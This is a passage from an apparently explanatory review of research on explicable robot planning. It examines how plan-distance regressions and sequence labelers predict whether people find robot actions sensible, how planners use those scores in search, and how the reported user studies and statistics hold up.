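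The other distances are larger. Suppose a state records where the robot, the device and the cup are. The two plans reach the same state after the first action. Each of the next four pairs of states shares one fact out of five, for a distance of 0.8, and each of the two extra actions adds 1. Dividing the total of 5.2 by seven steps gives a δ_S of about 0.74. Without the square brackets, it would be about 2.46.

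The only causal link between adjacent actions in the robot's plan joins driving to the desk and putting down the device. The expected plan has that link and two others, so δ_C is 2/3. The usual definition in planning also allows a causal link between an action and any later action that depends on it. Under that definition, the robot's plan has four links and the expected plan has the same four plus three more, so δ_C falls to 3/7, or about 0.43. A designer needs to use one definition throughout, because the regression is only meaningful for distances computed the same way as those in its training data.

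### Which expected plan to compare with

The human's model often allows several plans with the same cost. In the delivery example, taking the cup first costs the same as taking the device first. To choose between expected plans, Kulkarni and colleagues add up the unweighted plan distances for each one, square the sum, and take the plan with the smallest result.

Kulkarni and colleagues add only the action and causal-link distances in their full paper, but all three distances in the 2019 summary. In the delivery example, the two expected plans, cup-first and device-first, contain the same six distinct actions, and each shares one of its three adjacent links with the robot's plan. They therefore tie if the program uses only the action and causal-link distances. Adding the state-sequence distance breaks the tie, because it is about 0.74 for the device-first plan and 0.89 for the cup-first plan.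 Without it, the program would have to choose arbitrarily, and the regression could receive either state-sequence distance.

A more serious objection is that the annotator may have had in mind a different plan from the one used for comparison. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues concede in their book that the closest expected plan is only "a stand-in for this unknown plan". A distance function learned from it can therefore only approximate the one people use, though Sreedharan and colleagues think the approximation is often a reasonable guide.

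Using the closest expected plan can also understate how far the robot's plan departs from what an annotator expected. An annotator who was picturing the cup-first delivery would see a bigger departure than the distances show. The more expected plans there are, the closer the nearest one tends to be, regardless of what the annotator had in mind. Because the regression is fitted to real scores, it can correct for this understatement where it is similar from plan to plan, but it can't identify which annotators were comparing the robot's plan with a plan other than the closest one.

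The method is also somewhat circular. Finding the plan a person is comparing with requires knowing how that person measures difference, which the regression is supposed to learn. Kulkarni and colleagues avoid this by weighting the distances equally when they choose the closest plan. They choose only once, though a designer could choose again using the fitted function, refit it, and repeat until the choices stopped changing.

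People may also expect plans that are not quite optimal in their own model. Someone who plans imperfectly might expect a slightly roundabout delivery, and that plan would not be in the set. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that most work on interpretable robot behavior assumes people are perfectly rational.

### What the distances can miss

In *Measuring Plan Diversity*, a paper on diverse planning, Goldman and Kuter argue that earlier plan distances lack a theoretical basis and can give inconsistent results on the same plans. They propose a distance derived from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object.

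*Evaluating Diversity in Classical Planning* reports that two diversity measures fail to tell similar plans apart or to identify plans with unnecessary actions. This matters for explicability because unnecessary actions often puzzle people. If the rover in Zhang and colleagues' example kept driving back and forth between locations 1 and 4, the action distance would count the drive in each direction only once.

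The state-sequence distance would register the repeated drives, but a small delay can raise it too much. Suppose states record only the car's position, the expected plan is three squeezes, and the robot's plan pauses for one step before the same three squeezes. The robot's positions are 0, 1, 2 and 3, against 1, 2 and 3 in the expected plan. Compared step by step, none of the positions match, and the robot's plan has one extra step, so the distance is 4/4, the maximum. If the car paused after the squeezes instead, the distance would be only 1/4. A passenger might not care about either pause.

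*Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning* (2023) argues that current measures consider only the structure of plans, so they sometimes miss why two plans differ. In the example of the overly bright room, suppose the observer expects the robot to adjust the blinds. Switching off the lights and breaking the bulbs are both at action distance 1 from that plan, although only breaking the bulbs does any damage.

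Using several distances reduces these problems, since a difference between plans that doesn't change one distance may change another. But if two plans have the same three distances, the regression must give them the same score, even if people would find one much stranger.

### Training data and fit

For the car domain, Kulkarni and colleagues generated 40 plans for 16 planning problems, including explicable and inexplicable behavior. Twenty people with driving licenses judged the plans. Nineteen judged eight plans each and one judged seven, which gave 159 training samples. Each sample is one person's score for one plan. About four people judged each plan, so the 159 samples contain at most 40 different combinations of the three distances.

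The delivery dataset is smaller, with 40 samples and two annotators per plan, which implies 20 plans. However, the paper reports 20 plan instances for each of 13 problems, which would make 260 plans and 520 samples. The total was more likely 20 plans, since the paper also reports that some problems had more than one plan.

Kulkarni and colleagues compared four regression algorithms:

- Ridge regression predicts the score from a weighted sum of the three distances, with a penalty that keeps the weights small.
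- A decision tree divides the samples by yes-or-no tests, such as whether δ_S is above 0.5, and predicts the average score in each resulting group.
- AdaBoost trains a series of simple models and makes each new one concentrate on the samples that the earlier ones predicted badly.
- A random forest averages many decision trees, each trained on a random selection of the samples and limited to a random subset of the distances at each split.

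They measured the fit by R², the coefficient of determination:

R² = 1 − Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the score an annotator gave, ŷᵢ is the prediction and ȳ is the average score. A model that always predicts the average has an R² of 0, and perfect predictions give 1, or 100%.

| Algorithm | Car R² | Delivery R² |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 53.66% | 31.42% |
| AdaBoost | 61.31% | 66.99% |
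| Decision tree | 74.79% | 39.61% |
| Random forest | 90.45% | 75.29% |

The random forest did best in both domains, and Kulkarni and colleagues used it for planning. The figures they call accuracy are R² values. The forest's 75.29% in the delivery domain means that its typical error was about half the standard deviation of the scores, since √(1 − 0.7529) is about 0.50, not that it scored three plans in four correctly. The ratio was 0.31 for the forest in the car domain and 0.83 for ridge regression in the delivery domain. They do not report how widely the scores varied, so these ratios can't be converted into errors on the scale from 0 to 1.

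### Why the forest fits better than a weighted sum

Ridge regression and the forest may perform differently because people's judgments do not follow a weighted sum. In a weighted sum, raising δ_S by 0.1 always changes the predicted score by the same amount. People might instead tolerate small departures and object sharply to those beyond some threshold. They might also judge a departure in the states differently depending on whether they expected the actions. Decision trees can represent both patterns because they can test one distance, then another, and predict a different score for each combination.

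The other explanation is that the forest has memorized some of the training data. The car samples contain at most 40 combinations of distances and the delivery samples about 20. A tree with enough splits could put nearly every plan in its own group and predict the average score people gave that plan. That would produce a high R² on the training samples even if the distances had little to do with explicability.

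Kulkarni and colleagues do not clearly say whether their figures come from plans that were not used to train the regression. They report tuning settings such as the number and depth of the trees by grid search, trying many combinations and keeping the best. Grid searches usually test each combination on samples set aside from training, but the paper does not describe such a split.

Even a random split of the 159 car samples into training and test data might not have shown that the forest can score new plans. Three people's scores for a plan could have been in the training data and the fourth person's in the test data. The forest would then have been predicting a new opinion about a plan in its training data. Testing it on new plans requires keeping all the judgments of a plan on the same side of the split.

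In the delivery domain, the single decision tree's R² was 39.61% and the forest's was 75.29%. On its own training data, a fully grown tree fits at least as well as any forest that uses the same features, because it can predict the exact average score for each combination of distances. So either the figures come from samples outside the training data, or the grid search chose a shallow tree. Kulkarni and colleagues do not report which settings the search chose, so we can't tell which explanation is correct.

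The ridge figures are lower but less likely to reflect memorization, because ridge regression fits only three weights and a constant. In an ordinary linear fit, three meaningless features would on average account for about 8% of the variation among 40 plan scores, and about 16% among 20. The 53.66% in the car domain is far above both levels, which is good evidence that the distances track people's judgments there. The 31.42% in the delivery domain is weaker evidence, especially with so few plans.

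The delivery results also look unstable. The single tree scored about 13 percentage points higher than AdaBoost in the car domain but about 27 lower in the delivery domain. With 40 samples, a few unusual judgments could easily change which model does better. Disagreement between annotators also limits how high R² can go, because the regression predicts one score for each plan and can't match people who judge the same plan differently.

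### Where the human's model comes from

All the distances depend on a written model of what people expect. Kulkarni and colleagues argue that designers can often build one from the relevant norms or protocols, because in homes and factories there is usually a clear expectation of how a task should be done. They add that most products already contain some model of their users' expectations.

Sreedharan and colleagues give urban search and rescue as another case. The person and the robot may start with the same model, and their models diverge only as the robot's better sensors give it more information. If the robot keeps a copy of the starting model, it has a description of what the person expects, at least until the person also learns something new.

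For the car, Kulkarni and colleagues based the human's model on the majority answers to a questionnaire for drivers. For the delivery robot, a domain expert supplied both the robot's model and the human's, and based the human's on what people usually expect of robots with a similar shape. The delivery scores therefore depend on the expert's guess about people's expectations as well as on the regression. If the guess is wrong, the program measures distances to plans that people didn't expect.

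Some of the designer's work is easy to overlook. The car's robot model had three waiting actions at a four-way stop, while the human's model had one general waiting action. An action counts as shared in the distance calculations only if it has the same name in both plans, so Kulkarni and colleagues had to write a mapping between the two sets of names. They also gave some actions at the stop sign two versions in the robot model, so that the car could behave as people expected at a higher action cost.

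*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* similarly assumes some household expectations follow from common sense. People expect a robot to go to the kitchen if they told it to clean there, and to go through a door it has just opened. Such rules are much easier to write than a full planning model, but they only cover what the robot should do next. Kulkarni and colleagues need the preconditions, effects and costs of every action the person has in mind, because a planner has to derive whole plans from them.

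The norms argument is strongest for routine work. A factory protocol for moving parts may specify exactly which route a robot should take. A household may have a clear norm for where the cups go but none for whether the robot should fetch them before or after the plates. Norms for people also may not apply to robots.

### What each method asks of its designers and annotators

Sreedharan and colleagues call Zhang and colleagues' labeling approach model-free and Kulkarni and colleagues' approach model-based. Both approaches take the robot model as given and assume that the observer knows the robot's goal.

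| | Sequence labeler | Regression on plan distances |
|---|---|---|
| Written model of people's expectations | Not needed | Needed for each domain |
| Inputs | The action and the facts that hold after it, at every step | Three distances for the whole plan |
| What it learns to predict | A label for each action | The fraction of explicable actions |
| Main demand on data | Enough labeled plans to show which facts and sequences matter | Enough scored plans to relate three numbers to a score |

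The regression has only three inputs, so it has far less to learn than a labeler that needs a weight for each relevant combination of facts and labels. Kulkarni and colleagues had to get their scores from people, whereas the synthetic rover test used a rule. A training set of 40 plans or fewer is more plausible for three features than for a large number of them.

Regression saves less on annotators' time than on features, because Kulkarni and colleagues' annotators still had to judge every action. The regression then averages those marks into a single score, which loses the information about which actions people found odd. It can predict that a plan will score 0.75, but it can't identify the late turn signal as the reason. A labeler predicts whether people will find each action odd, so a designer can see where the problems are likely to be.

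Kulkarni and colleagues consider a written model scientifically useful because it lets them test how established plan distances relate to the comparison people make implicitly. They report how well the regression predicts scores from all three distances together, but not the ridge weights or the fit with one distance left out, so readers cannot tell which distance matters most. In the lane-change example, the late signal could be impossible to detect without the state-sequence distance, so the fit without that distance would have been informative.

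Kulkarni and colleagues also require the written model to describe the world with the same facts as the robot model, though its actions can differ, including in their preconditions, effects and costs. An observer who thinks of a rover's work as "collect", "store" and "observe" doesn't fit that assumption well. They leave this for future work and suggest that the distances may need rethinking when experts and non-experts describe a task at different levels of detail.

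## How does a planner use a learned score while it searches?

The simplest way to use a learned score, whether it comes from a labeler or a regression, is to have an ordinary planner produce several finished plans and then pick the one with the highest predicted score. A planner can also use the score while it builds a plan, to decide which partial plans to extend. This can find explicable plans that an ordinary planner would never produce, but the planner has to score each partial plan before the remaining steps have been chosen.

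### Choosing among finished plans

Zhang and colleagues suggest taking candidates from plans whose cost is within some bound of the minimum, or from a set of plans that is diverse according to plan distances. The CRF labels every action in each candidate, and the robot carries out the plan with the highest fraction of explicable actions.

The result depends heavily on which plans are candidates. In the bright-room example, blocking the window used 2 units of battery power and adjusting the blinds used 5. If candidates can use at most twice as much power as the plan that uses the least, adjusting the blinds is excluded, however well it would have scored. The plans that use little power may also be very similar, such as 20 slightly different routes to the same window.

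To test selection on the synthetic rover problem, Zhang and colleagues paired one public goal with 20 different sets of hidden goals and used the rover's plans for these 20 problems as the candidates. They repeated this for 50 public goals at each level of difficulty. One method used a labeler trained on 1,900 samples to pick the plan with the highest predicted score, and the other picked a plan at random. They then scored both choices with the rule that had supplied the training labels.

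Plans picked by score and plans picked at random performed similarly with at most one hidden goal. As the number of hidden goals rose, the plans picked at random got worse faster. Above a maximum of one hidden goal, almost all the differences in explicability were significant at the 0.001 level. The differences in predictability were significant at the 0.01 level with maximums of three, five and six hidden goals. The labeler can therefore rank plans better than chance, which had been in doubt because its prediction errors varied widely.

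Random choice is a weak baseline, though. All rover actions have the same cost and hidden goals add detours, so picking the shortest of the 20 plans might have worked well without any labels. Zhang and colleagues do not report that comparison. Their candidates also served different hidden goals, but a robot that must visit a particular location can't choose a plan that skips it. Its candidates would probably differ less, so choosing among them would help less.

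### Filling in the future with a relaxed plan

Zhang and colleagues consider it more efficient to use the score during planning, and do so in FastForward, a planner described in *The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2011). FastForward estimates a state's distance from the goal by solving an easier version of the problem, in which actions make facts true but never make any false. The solution is called a relaxed plan, and its length is the estimate.

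Suppose a rover at location 4 has to make observations at locations 3 and 5, on either side of it. It needs three drives: to 3, back to 4, and on to 5. In the relaxed problem, the rover still counts as being at 4 after it drives to 3, so it can drive from 4 to 5 without going back. The relaxed plan has only two drives. The rover can't carry it out, but a program can find it quickly.

Zhang and colleagues use the relaxed plan as a guess about the rest of the robot's plan. Their search works as follows:

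1. Take a state from a waiting list, which at first holds only the starting state. If the goal holds in that state, return the plan that led there.
2. Generate every state the robot can reach from it with one more action.
3. For each new state, find a relaxed plan to the goal and add it to the end of the actions taken so far.
4. Label the combined sequence with the CRF and compute its predicted explicability and predictability.
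5. Combine these scores with FastForward's usual estimate of the remaining cost to get one number, where lower is better.
6. If the best new state has a lower number than the best so far, clear the waiting list and continue from that state alone. Otherwise, add all the new states to the list.

Zhang and colleagues do not give the formula for step 5. In the 2015 preprint, the algorithm resets the best number so far each time it takes a state from the list. Any new state then counts as an improvement, so the search always commits to the best immediate successor. The 2017 version corrects this.

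Step 6 is a form of what Hoffmann and Nebel call enforced hill-climbing. It is fast because the planner never reconsiders an action it has committed to, so a wrong prediction early in the search can permanently rule out better plans. FastForward switches to a slower, more thorough search if hill-climbing fails to reach the goal, but a plan that reaches the goal in a baffling way doesn't trigger that switch.

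Relaxed plans were designed to estimate length and are less suitable as input to a labeler. In the rover example, the relaxed plan leaves out the drive back to 4. Driving back and forth makes many rover plans inexplicable, so the predicted score can be too high until the search reaches the return trip.

The order of actions in a relaxed plan is another difficulty. Several actions can share a time step, and Hoffmann and Nebel put them in whatever order the program selected them. This doesn't affect the plan's length, but it can change the labels. For example, if a car signals and edges over at the same step, the signal could be placed first or last.

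The labeler also has less information about future actions. A relaxed plan doesn't give reliable states, so Zhang and colleagues use only the action descriptions for this part of the sequence. The labeler's input includes the rover's navigation action, but not where the rover will be or what it will be carrying. Predictions should improve as the search nears the goal and real states replace the guesses, but by then the planner has committed to most of the plan.

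### What synthesis added to the rover's plans

Zhang and colleagues compared this planner with plain FastForward in six trials of 100 rover problems, with up to six hidden goals. They kept only the problems where FastForward's plan had a predicted explicability below 0.85, because they wanted cases with room for improvement.

When the planner used only predicted explicability, its plans were significantly more explicable in all six trials, and the difference in predictability was smaller. When it used only predicted predictability, both scores rose significantly in every trial. Zhang and colleagues expected the second result because an action must have a current task to count as predictable, so raising predictability tends to raise explicability too.

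The more predictable plans were also longer:

| Trial | FastForward, average steps | Using predicted predictability | Added length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 7.3% |
| 2 | 24.0 | 26.3 | 9.6% |
| 3 | 24.1 | 25.2 | 4.6% |
| 4 | 23.9 | 24.0 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 5.9% |
| 6 | 22.4 | 25.0 | 11.6% |
| All six | 23.1 | 24.6 | 6.5% |

Zhang and colleagues report that plans were about 10% longer, but their step counts show an average increase of 6.5%, and only trial 6 exceeds 10%. They do not report lengths for the planner that used explicability alone, so its effect on plan length is unknown. FastForward doesn't guarantee the shortest plan, so the increase over the true minimum could be larger.

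The way Zhang and colleagues chose the problems may exaggerate the gain in scores. Some FastForward plans fall below 0.85 because they really are odd, and others because the labeler underestimates them. Keeping only plans with low predicted scores favors both kinds. If the labeler also supplied the final scores, the comparison would set underestimated plans against plans that the search picked for their high predicted scores. Zhang and colleagues state that the rule scored the plans in the selection test, but they do not say what scored them in the synthesis test.

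### Planning for a person who also acts

In the work described so far, the person only watches. The full 2018 version of *Interactive Plan Explicability in Human-Robot Teaming*, by Zakershahrak, Sonawane, Gong and Zhang, applies the method to a person and a robot working together. Each plan contains the actions of both, and the robot predicts the person's actions from an approximate model of how that person plans.

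The setting is a simulated building after a disaster. A person at a command center has the old floor plan and clicks on the room the robot should visit next. The person can change the destination at any time. The robot always obeys and takes the shortest route it can find, but its sensors may detect blocked paths that are not on the person's map. A sensible detour around a blocked corridor is puzzling to someone who doesn't know about the blockage.

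Zakershahrak and Zhang trained the labeler on 34 traces from 16 problems, each with four rooms to visit. People had judged whether each robot action in these traces made sense. For each problem, Zakershahrak and Zhang also added 1,000 copies of the traces with the object names changed, so that the labeler wouldn't depend on particular names. The copies contain no new human judgments.

During a task, the robot compares what the person does with what it predicted. If they differ, it plans again from the current state. It also gives the labeler the actions already taken, so the labeler scores the new plan as a continuation of them.

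Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Zakershahrak and Zhang give their heuristic in full. The search extends the partial plan with the lowest total of cost so far plus

h = (1 − F) × N × r + r

Here r is the number of actions in the relaxed plan, N is the length of the whole sequence including the relaxed plan, and F is the predicted explicability score of the whole sequence. Suppose the team has taken 4 actions and the relaxed plan has 6 more, so r is 6 and N is 10. If F is 0.8, h is 0.2 × 10 × 6 + 6 = 18. If F is 1, h is 6.

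Since (1 − F) × N is the number of inexplicable actions, the formula equals r × (1 + number of inexplicable actions). The example has two such actions, so h is 6 × 3 = 18. The heuristic therefore counts inexplicable actions instead of averaging over the plan. Adding explicable actions to dilute the inexplicable ones raises h, which removes one of the incentives for padding that the plain fraction creates.

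However, the penalty shrinks as the plan nears its end. The same two odd actions add 12 to h with six actions to go, 2 with one action to go, and nothing once the plan is complete. The penalty is therefore large if the labeler detects them from the start and small if it detects them only near the end. When it detects them from the start of a ten-action plan, the total after the first action is 1 + 9 × 3 = 28. A plan with no odd actions has a total equal to its length, provided the relaxed plans estimate that length correctly, so the search would finish a sensible plan of up to 27 actions before it continued with the ten-action one. The formula also omits α, so a designer can't directly adjust how much extra cost the team should accept.

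On four test problems, Zakershahrak and Zhang compared these plans with plain FastForward's and with plans that people produced by directing the robot. The overall fraction of explicable actions was 0.820 for their planner, 0.672 for FastForward and 0.811 for the human plans. The two planners tied on the first and fourth problems, at 1.0 and 0.8. Using the heuristic raised the score from 0.56 to 0.714 on the second problem and from 0.629 to 0.757 on the third. The four scores average 0.82 for their planner and 0.75 for FastForward, a gap of about 7 percentage points. The overall gap is about twice as large because it pools all the actions, which gives long plans more weight.

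Zakershahrak and Zhang write that their planner's score differs from the human plans' by 0.1% and from FastForward's by 13.9%, but their overall figures give differences of 0.9 and 14.8 percentage points. The 13.9 is the gap between the human plans and FastForward. The shorter 2019 version has the same mismatch.

It is also unclear who labeled the planners' test plans. Zakershahrak and Zhang describe people labeling the training traces but do not mention anyone labeling the test plans, and they leave tests of team performance with people to future work. The 0.820 and 0.672 are therefore most likely the CRF's own predictions. If so, they show that the search raised the score it was designed to raise, which is weak evidence that people would find the plans more sensible.

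Zakershahrak and Zhang count every human action as explicable, which they admit is debatable. A plan with more human commands therefore gets a higher score. If 3 of 10 robot actions are odd, the score is 0.7, but adding four human commands raises it to 11/14, or 0.79. They note that people tended to change their commands during the task and that the explicable plan they illustrate resembles the human plan in this respect. Some of the gain over FastForward could therefore come from the number of commands.

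### Why the first plan found may not be the best

Both of these planners stop at the first complete plan, which is a problem because the explicability score can rise or fall as a plan grows. Kulkarni and colleagues give the example of a car that turns left into a parking space, parks, and only then turns on its left signal. The first two actions make sense, so the score is 1/1 after the first and 2/2 after the second. The late signal lowers it to 2/3.

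Each action adds to a plan's cost, so a planner that has found a plan costing 10 can discard any partial plan that already costs more than 10. But it can't discard a partial plan for having a low explicability score, since later actions may raise the score.

Suppose a search always extends the partial plan with the highest score and has only two plans to consider. In plan A, the car signals late, and the goal requires the signal to be on. Plan B starts with an odd action, followed by three that make sense.

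| Actions taken | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 2/3 (complete) | 2/3 |
| 4 | | 3/4 (complete) |

After one action, A scores 1 and B scores 0, so the search extends A. It keeps extending A until the plan is complete, because even A's score of 2/3 is higher than B's 0. If the search stopped there, the robot would carry out A, although B would have reached 3/4.

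Kulkarni and colleagues therefore keep searching. Their method, reconciliation search, modifies Fast Downward, a planner described in *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011). A designer sets a maximum cost. The search repeatedly takes the partial plan with the highest predicted score from a waiting list, saves it if it reaches the goal, and adds its continuations within the maximum cost to the list. It stops when no partial plans remain and returns a set of plans with different scores.

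The maximum cost partly replaces α. Kulkarni and colleagues define the best plan as the one that minimizes cost plus distance, but their search ignores cost differences between plans within the maximum. A designer who wants to balance cost and distance has to compare the saved plans after the search.

The program scores a partial plan by comparing it with a plan that reaches the same state in the human's model. The regression then predicts the score from the distances between the two plans. This comparison can miss a detour. Suppose a delivery robot should go from the kitchen to the employee's desk but drives straight to reception first. The natural way to get to reception is also to drive straight there, so all three distances are 0 until the robot leaves reception. Sreedharan and colleagues mention the alternative of comparing a partial plan with the opening of an expected plan, which would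 detect the wrong turn immediately. Another problem is that the regression is trained on finished plans, but the search mostly applies it to unfinished ones.

Kulkarni and colleagues write that the search generates every valid plan without loops up to the maximum cost, but their printed algorithm doesn't quite do this. It returns to a state it has already expanded only if the last step there raises the predicted score, so it drops some routes that could have led to good plans.

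The search was tested on 13 new problems for the simulated car, with a high maximum cost. Over the first eight solutions to each problem, it found plans with higher and higher predicted scores. The explicable plan cost more than the cost-optimal plan in seven problems. In the other six it cost the same, so the car could have behaved more explicably at no extra cost if its planner had used the score to choose between cost-optimal plans.

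### Why the winning score is usually too high

A longer search finds higher predicted scores partly because it finds better plans and partly because it finds plans that the model overestimates. To see how large the second effect can be, suppose 20 plans all have a true score of 0.80, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 20 predictions averages about 0.99, because the highest of 20 normal errors averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If the model can't predict scores above 1, that average is still about 0.97.

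All the plans in this example are equally good, so the choice itself is fine, but it is a mistake to believe the winning score. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse* and showed that the resulting disappointment can be substantial. Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their example with only three equally good options, where the top estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations. With the errors above, three plans would be enough to raise the winning score to about 0.885.

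A planner may examine thousands of plans, and the one with the highest score is likely to be overrated. The highest of 1,000 independent normal errors averages about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. The real effect is smaller because plans in one search share many actions, so their errors are correlated. But a search for high scores also tends to find plans that the model systematically overrates. For instance, a CRF can smooth over an isolated odd action, so the search may favor plans whose oddities are isolated. A random forest limits the overestimate somewhat, because it averages training scores and can't predict anything above the highest of them.

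More accurate predictions reduce the problem. If the standard deviation of the errors were 0.05 instead of 0.1, the winning score in the example would average about 0.89. Large true differences between the plans also help, as Smith and Winkler confirm in the 2007 correction to their paper, because a clearly better plan can win without an error in its favor.

Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustment, which moves each estimate toward what one would have expected beforehand. In a simple version, the adjusted score is

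average + w × (prediction − average)

where w is the variance of the true scores divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. If the true scores and the errors both have a standard deviation of 0.1, w is 1/2. With an average of 0.80, a prediction of 0.99 becomes about 0.90. When all the plans are equally good, w is 0 and every score becomes 0.80.

If w is the same for every plan, the adjustment doesn't change which plan has the highest score, but it can change how much extra cost a robot will accept for it. Suppose the robot minimizes cost + 8 × (1 − score), and a plan predicted to score 0.99 costs 1 unit more than one predicted to score 0.80. Without the adjustment, the higher score offsets 8 × 0.19 = 1.52 units of cost, so the robot chooses the higher-scoring plan. The adjustment halves that offset to 0.76 units, which is less than the extra cost, so the robot chooses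 the lower-scoring plan.

New human judgments of the winning plan avoid the bias because their errors did not affect which plan was chosen. A second model trained on separate labels is a weaker check because two models that use the same features are likely to share some errors. Zhang and colleagues' selection test avoided the bias because the rule scored the plans after the labeler had chosen them. In Kulkarni and colleagues' work, the same regression guided the search and produced the rising scores, so the scores would probably have risen somewhat even if the regression's errors were large.

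## Do people find the resulting plans more expected?

In three studies, people judged plans built with a learned explicability score and cost-optimal plans for the same problems. In all three, they marked a larger share of actions as explicable in the plans built with the score. These new human judgments of finished plans avoid the upward bias in a planner's own predictions. However, each study compared these plans only with those from a planner that does not account for the observer. The studies therefore show that accounting for the observer helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from learning.

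| | Block towers | Simulated car | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned score | Sequence labeler | Regression on plan distances | Regression on plan distances |
| Test problems | 8 | 13 | 8 |
| Participants | 13 | 10 | 9 |
| Result, compared with cost-optimal plans | 97.3% of actions explicable, against 77.8% | Higher average score in all 13 problems | Higher scores |
| Extra cost of the more explicable plans | Not reported | In 7 of 13 problems | In every problem |

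### Heavy and light blocks

Zhang and colleagues had a physical robot build towers from blocks on a table. Some blocks were light, and others were heavy and took more effort to pick up. The blocks looked alike to people, but the robot could tell them apart by their markers. Participants knew what the robot had to build but could not see why it sometimes used a longer plan.

In one test problem, a heavy block stood on the left of the table and the robot had to build a tower of three. The cost-optimal plan put the two light blocks on top of the heavy one, while the more explicable plan moved the heavy one. Suppose the light blocks were already stacked. An observer who thinks all blocks weigh the same would expect one move, putting the third block on the stack. The cost-optimal robot instead uses two moves to rebuild the stack on the heavy block. If moving a light block costs 1 and moving a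 heavy one costs 5, those two moves cost 2 in total, compared with 5 for the expected move.

The training set consisted of hand-made plans for 23 problems, all with towers of three blocks. Zhang and colleagues mention no outside annotators at this stage, so they probably labeled the plans themselves. They then copied each plan with different object names, which gave about 15,000 training samples but no new judgments.

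The researchers created eight new problems with towers of three to five blocks. For each problem, they filmed the robot carrying out a cost-optimal plan and a plan built with the learned score. Thirteen people recruited on campus labeled the actions in both videos and rated each plan from 1 to 10. The participants labeled 77.8% of the actions in the cost-optimal plans "building tower", compared with 97.3% in the plans built with the learned score. The average rating rose from 6.92 to 9.65. Both the ratings and the plans' explicability scores differed significantly in a paired t-test (p < 0.001), which compares the two plans for the same problem or person.

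Zhang and colleagues don't report how much effort the more explicable plans require, although the two plans differ because heavy blocks take more effort to lift. The gain of 2.73 rating points might have required one extra heavy lift per tower or several.

They also wanted to check that the labeler's predictions agree with people's labels, but they report no action-by-action comparison. The 97.3% figure is indirect evidence of agreement, since the planner searched for actions that the labeler would mark as explicable. It doesn't show whether the labeler would have flagged the actions that people left blank in the cost-optimal plans.

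### How far the block-tower result reaches

Zhang and colleagues tested only problems in which a plan was likely to look odd. That is a sensible way to test whether the planner can repair odd plans, but it overstates the average benefit. In their training set, another plan was more explicable than the cost-optimal one in only 4 of the 23 problems (17%). If that share were typical, and the two planners did equally well on all other problems, the average gain would be about 3 percentage points in explicable actions and half a point in the rating. But odd plans are the ones that would startle someone working next to the robot, so a designer may care more about those than about the average.

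The p-value is probably too small if the test used all 104 pairs of ratings, which came from thirteen people judging eight problems each. One person's eight pairs are not independent, because someone who dislikes roundabout plans will mark them down every time. Zhang and colleagues do not state whether the test used all 104 pairs or one average per person.

The difference would probably still be significant at p < 0.001 under the stricter analysis. With 13 personal averages, that requires a t statistic above about 4.3. A mean difference of 2.73 points is enough unless the standard deviation of the differences across people is more than about 2.3 points. People would have to disagree a lot to produce that much variation, given how close the better plans came to a perfect rating.

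Each participant saw both plans for every problem, which makes the comparison more sensitive but may also exaggerate the difference between the plans. Someone who has just watched the robot place one block on a stack may find it stranger to see the robot take the same stack apart. Zhang and colleagues do not report the order of the videos. A study that showed each person only one plan would measure how odd the cost-optimal plan looks on its own, which is how a coworker would usually see it.

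### Do the action labels agree with the ratings?

The explicability score assumes that a plan's fraction of explicable actions reflects how well people understand the whole plan. To check this, Zhang and colleagues compared each fraction with the participant's overall rating, using Cronbach's alpha. Researchers normally use alpha to see whether several questions in a questionnaire measure the same thing. For two measures it is

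α = 2 · (1 − (V₁ + V₂) / V₁₊₂)

where V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the two measures and V₁₊₂ is the variance of their sum. If the measures are unrelated, the variance of the sum is just V₁ + V₂ and alpha is 0. If they are identical, the variance of the sum is four times that of either one, and alpha is 1.

After normalizing the ratings, Zhang and colleagues got an alpha of 0.78 for the plans built with the learned score and 0.67 for the cost-optimal plans. They do not report the correlations, but these are at least 0.64 and 0.50. Those limits assume equal variances, in which case alpha is 2r / (1 + r), where r is the correlation. Unequal variances would make the correlations higher.

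A correlation of 0.50 is useful but modest. If the scores were normally distributed, then in a random pair of judgments of cost-optimal plans, the judgment with the higher fraction would also have the higher rating about two times in three. The correlation is probably stronger across both kinds of plan together, because the two kinds differ so clearly on both measures.

Some of the agreement may have little to do with the plans. A generous participant leaves few labels blank and also gives high ratings, which raises alpha even if they can't tell a good plan from a bad one. Participants also rated each plan right after labeling it, and someone who has just left three actions blank is unlikely to give the plan a 10. Ratings from a second group who had not labeled any actions would be a stricter check.

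Alpha also ignores differences in level, and the two measures fall by different amounts. From the better plans to the cost-optimal ones, the average fraction drops by 0.20, from 0.98 to 0.78. The rating drops by 2.73 points on a scale that spans 9 points, or 0.30 of its range. An odd action may therefore bother people more than the fraction reflects, which would fit the earlier worry that one alarming step barely changes the score of a long plan. People may also simply avoid giving high ratings to any plan with a visible flaw.

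### Cars and coffee cups

*Explicable Robot Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2016) reports both tests of regression on plan distances. For the simulated car, ten people scored plans for the 13 test problems. In all 13, the plan the search found using the regression scored higher on average than the cost-optimal plan.

Kulkarni and colleagues present the scores and costs as graphs, without averages or a significance test. If each planner were equally likely to win any given problem, the regression would win all 13 only once in 8,192 tries, so chance differences between problems are a poor explanation for the result. This calculation doesn't account for differences between people, and ten drivers are a small sample.

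Improving on a planner that considers only cost was easiest in the six problems where the more explicable plan had no extra cost. Signaling after a lane change may have the same cost as signaling before it, so such a planner can't distinguish the sensible order from the other, and almost any rule about signals would have done better.

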